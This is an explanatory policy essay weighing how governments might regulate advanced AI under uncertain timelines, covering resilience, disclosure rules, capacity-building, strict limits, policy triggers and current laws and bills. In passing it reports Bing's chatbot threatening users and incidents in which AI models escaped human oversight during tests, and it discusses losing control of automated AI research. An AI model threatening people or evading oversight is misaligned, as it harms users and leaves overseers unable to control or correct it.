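*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restrictions deserve more suspicion if they respond to harm that hasn't happened yet, burden people who didn't cause it, or bypass the normal democratic process. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

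Software security shows how resilience can work. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws in programs on a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools improved security. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI in the same way. They would also have governments screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would reduce the danger of biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI.

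Advocates of resilience argue that restrictions on who can have powerful AI would gain at most a few months, because rivals and open models catch up. That gain seems small if progress is slow, but it could be large during an intelligence explosion. If AI research ran at ten times its usual pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. Resilience also protects better against people who misuse AI than against the loss of control over AI research inside a company.

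Governments have also done little to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this, and blame the number of agencies, legislators and businesses that have to cooperate. Nobody can secure thousands of hospitals with a single order, which is all a president needs to restrict a company.

### Rules that produce evidence

Other researchers object to the demand for strong evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that it favours inaction, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers they discover, since the documents could be used against them in court.

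Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is fair where AI companies withhold what they know, but it is weaker for forecasts. Smoking was already killing people when tobacco companies denied it, whereas nobody has data showing what AI will do in 2029.

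*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Five of its authors had industry affiliations that the article didn't list, which is a reason to read it more carefully but doesn't make its argument wrong.

*Pitfalls* distinguishes rules about what companies may do with AI from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a nutrition label requirement is the second. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce the second kind sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

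They propose 15 measures of this kind, including registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and documenting how to shut a model down. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and five partly. Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute that tests AI.

Supporters of evidence-based policy now want many of the same measures. They would encourage companies to let trusted outsiders test models before release, require companies to disclose more, and monitor harm after release. They would also protect independent researchers, who risk bans or lawsuits because they often have to get round a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it is. They would fix weaknesses that are already obvious, such as badly secured software, without waiting to learn how much worse AI will make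 them.

The two sides still disagree about what a government should do if the evidence remains limited. Casper and colleagues call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the possible harm. That is probably true of registering a model, but outside assessments cost more, and that cost burdens small companies more than large ones. A government can learn from evidence rules that a company has automated its research, but the rules give it no power to respond, which matters if progress is fast.

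### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments build that power without using it yet. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while gathering information, hiring experts, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and helping companies guard their models against theft. This resembles the capacity-building policy in the earlier loss table. Winter and Bullock chose this approach because governments have been bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

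Most of the burden would fall on taxpayers. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that the government later abandoned. According to Winter and Bullock, it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Winter and Bullock would follow reporting with independent audits, which cost more but let someone check whether companies keep their promises.

They think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparations. If a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted and a 5% chance of helping the world through a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, they would consider it well worth the money. Sarma and colleagues, in the RAND review, point out that this reasoning can justify nearly any spending on safety. It doesn't help a minister decide whether to spend the next billion on inspectors, hospital security or pandemic vaccines. Governments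 may also run out of qualified staff before they run out of money, because they struggle to hire AI experts, who can earn many times more in the private sector.

A common objection is that officials with the power to intervene will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on legislators to supervise the officials. They also leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could turn them against its opponents. This reduces the risk of abuse but makes their plan slower, since a government would want emergency powers if AI research suddenly sped up.

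A bigger problem is that Winter and Bullock themselves say the institutions take years to build, which is why they think governments can't wait until transformative AI arrives. If the AI Futures Project is right that transformative AI will arrive in 2027, institutions begun in 2026 would be unfinished when they were needed. Winter and Bullock agree that preparation may stop being enough and that stronger rules could then become necessary, but they disagree with supporters of strict limits about whether that time has come.

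### The case for strict limits now

Supporters of strict limits can start from the same facts and argue for resolving the evidence dilemma by acting early, since a fast takeoff could be over before new rules were ready. Sarma and colleagues partly concede this, warning that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

The strictest proposals would prohibit advanced AI development by treaty, or license only systems that developers had already proved safe. More moderate campaigners want the government to set and enforce rules for companies. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the US Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cites incidents over the summer in which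 AI models escaped human oversight. It calls the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward, but says the companies decide how far those commitments go.

Incidents like these strengthen the case because they have already happened, so people can take them seriously without relying on a forecast of 2029. They show that companies can lose control of current systems during tests, but not how soon AI could do all AI research, so they support compulsory testing more directly than a halt to development.

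Critics reply that research would move abroad. Winter and Bullock expect authoritarian states to continue the research whatever democracies do, and doubt that restrictions would make a catastrophe less likely overall. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, whose scarcity makes nuclear weapons easier to control. Supporters can answer that the most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Controlling the supply of these chips would help as long as progress depends on them, but training methods that need fewer chips would make it less effective.

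In April 2026 Winter and Bullock also argued that a treaty banning advanced development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. A ban still looks unlikely, but politicians have since taken up milder restrictions, including licences, that would have seemed ambitious in the spring. A minister should therefore be careful about rejecting a policy only because it looks politically impossible this year.

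### Matching policies to evidence

Sarma and colleagues suggest separating policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international cooperation. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume fast progress, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes slow progress. Officials should say which assumption a policy depends on and plan to revisit it.

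Politicians seem to accept the first group fairly readily. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in a meeting with two members of Congress broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten the economy and national security, despite uncertainty about timing and disagreement over what "AGI" meant.

Officials should also base different policies on different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI has been shown to do, and officials should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because missing a dangerous capability would be much worse than building a testing centre too early. Support for research and training should stay steady, since stopping and restarting it whenever forecasts change would waste money. Help for workers can wait until AI has measurable effects on jobs and wages.

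Passing the laws and setting up the programmes for better unemployment insurance and retraining can take years, so a government needs to do this before it sees mass job losses. But retraining might fail if AI automated many kinds of office work at once, because workers would have few new jobs to train for.

### Triggers on paper and in practice

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing policy, such as an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a particular response, because thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what it means when AI crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

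Their second example illustrates the difficulty. Winter and Bullock report that engineers at some leading companies already say AI writes most of their code. AI may therefore already have automated more than half of the work if the measure is code written, but not if it is how often AI decides what to study next. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could choose the second measure.

To support their warning, Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and many other difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. This doesn't really show whether automatic triggers work, because governments had never promised to act when AI passed those tests. AI companies did make promises of this kind, so their record is more informative.

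Anthropic had committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, even if its competitors carried on. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). RAND worried that people would argue about whether a threshold had been crossed, but here the company could simply withdraw its promise. A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its competitors, so it has more reason to withdraw its promise as the pause gets closer.

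Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. In their reaction to the essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Delaying one large training run may do little if the company continues smaller experiments, as Anthropic has, and other companies carry on as before.

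The same announcement included a simpler rule, which Anthropic can also drop. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that advances AI capabilities. The wait applies to every such model, so the company doesn't have to decide whether one has crossed a disputed threshold.

Thresholds in law are harder to withdraw, but they can go out of date. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The full cost was higher, because that figure excludes earlier experiments, but a dangerous model could still have fallen outside the law because it cost too little to train. Winter and Bullock would let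 an agency set and update such definitions, although this gives unelected officials more power.

Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power when those thresholds determine only who has to file reports. If such a threshold is slightly wrong, a company does some unnecessary paperwork. A wrong threshold for stopping research could do far more damage, whether it is too low or too high. The record therefore supports automatic triggers for formal reviews and for duties that are easy to meet more than for strict limits. A legislature that wanted a faster response could let a trigger start temporary limits that lapse unless legislators vote to renew them. A false alarm would then delay research by months instead of years.

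### Laws and agreements so far

Most of the laws already in force require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, makes the largest AI developers publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. Leading companies were already publishing similar plans voluntarily, so the law adds little cost. The law also protects employees who report such risks, but only those whose job is to assess or manage them. A programmer who noticed a danger by chance might have to rely on other laws.

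The European Union's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, go further than California's. Under the code of practice that explains how to comply, companies write a detailed safety framework and a separate report on each of the most capable models, and send some of these documents to the European AI Office. If progress is fast, the office will know more than California's regulators. But most of the leading companies are American, and the office may get little warning about a system that a company uses only in its own laboratories. The law is also unclear about when a modified model counts as a new one, which could mean extra work for companies even if AI never becomes dangerous.

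The American government has moved faster by relying on voluntary agreement. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and they must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard. An auditor can report a problem within weeks, which would be valuable if progress is fast. But because the audits are voluntary, a company that disliked the findings might withdraw.

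Members of Congress want to make oversight compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

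The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who had released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

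A company could automate all its research with a system it never released, so a rule that applied only at release would come too late. Evaluators inside the company could see the automation happening. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, well after the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research. If the split panel's 10% camp is right, the delay would probably do little harm and give the regulator time to hire.

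A law's strength can also depend on how much evidence it demands. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A court would be a useful check on officials who exaggerate a danger, but if experts disagree as much as the split panel does, a government might be unable to prove that a catastrophe was imminent until it was too late to prevent it.

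In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The agreement could answer the objection that restrictions just move research abroad, but only if it contained restrictions and the countries with leading AI companies joined. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If AI advances quickly, Britain could spend 2027 negotiating principles and have no new powers of its own when it needs them.

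| Measure | Cost if progress is slow | Benefit if progress is fast | When it could act | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Little extra paperwork | Public information and some protected warnings, but no power to stop a company | Now | California can repeal it, or Congress can override it |
| EU duties | More paperwork and some legal uncertainty | Detailed reports to a regulator | Now | Officials can update details, but changing the main definitions needs new law |
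| US accord | Audits and safety staff at six companies | Early warnings from auditors, if companies cooperate | By January 2027 | Companies can withdraw |
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator and regular tests | Power to block dangerous models | After Congress passes it and the regulator starts work | New federal law |
| MONITOR Act | Delays to useful products, and an advantage for large firms | Control over releases, but perhaps not over internal use | After Congress passes it and the regulator starts work | New federal law |
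| SAFE AI Act | Inspections, lawsuits and possibly slower research | Evaluators inside companies and limits on the growth of capabilities | Mostly 18 months after it becomes law | New federal law |
| Manchester Compact | Diplomats' time | Shared rules, if countries agree to more than principles | During 2027 at the earliest | Depends on the text |

The measures that work soonest give a government information, while those that could stop a company take longest. If the 80% camp is right, the most useful change to the stronger bills might be to bring a few powers, such as access for evaluators, into force before the whole system is ready.

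The bottom rows of the last column may make federal laws look easier to undo than they are. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so an unnecessary rule could last for years. Because Congress acts so slowly, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for a decade, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The proposal would have blocked the states' rules without replacing them, and Congress might have been unable to act if AI then advanced quickly. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would still have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, so states could keep trying out rules that Congress might later copy or reject.
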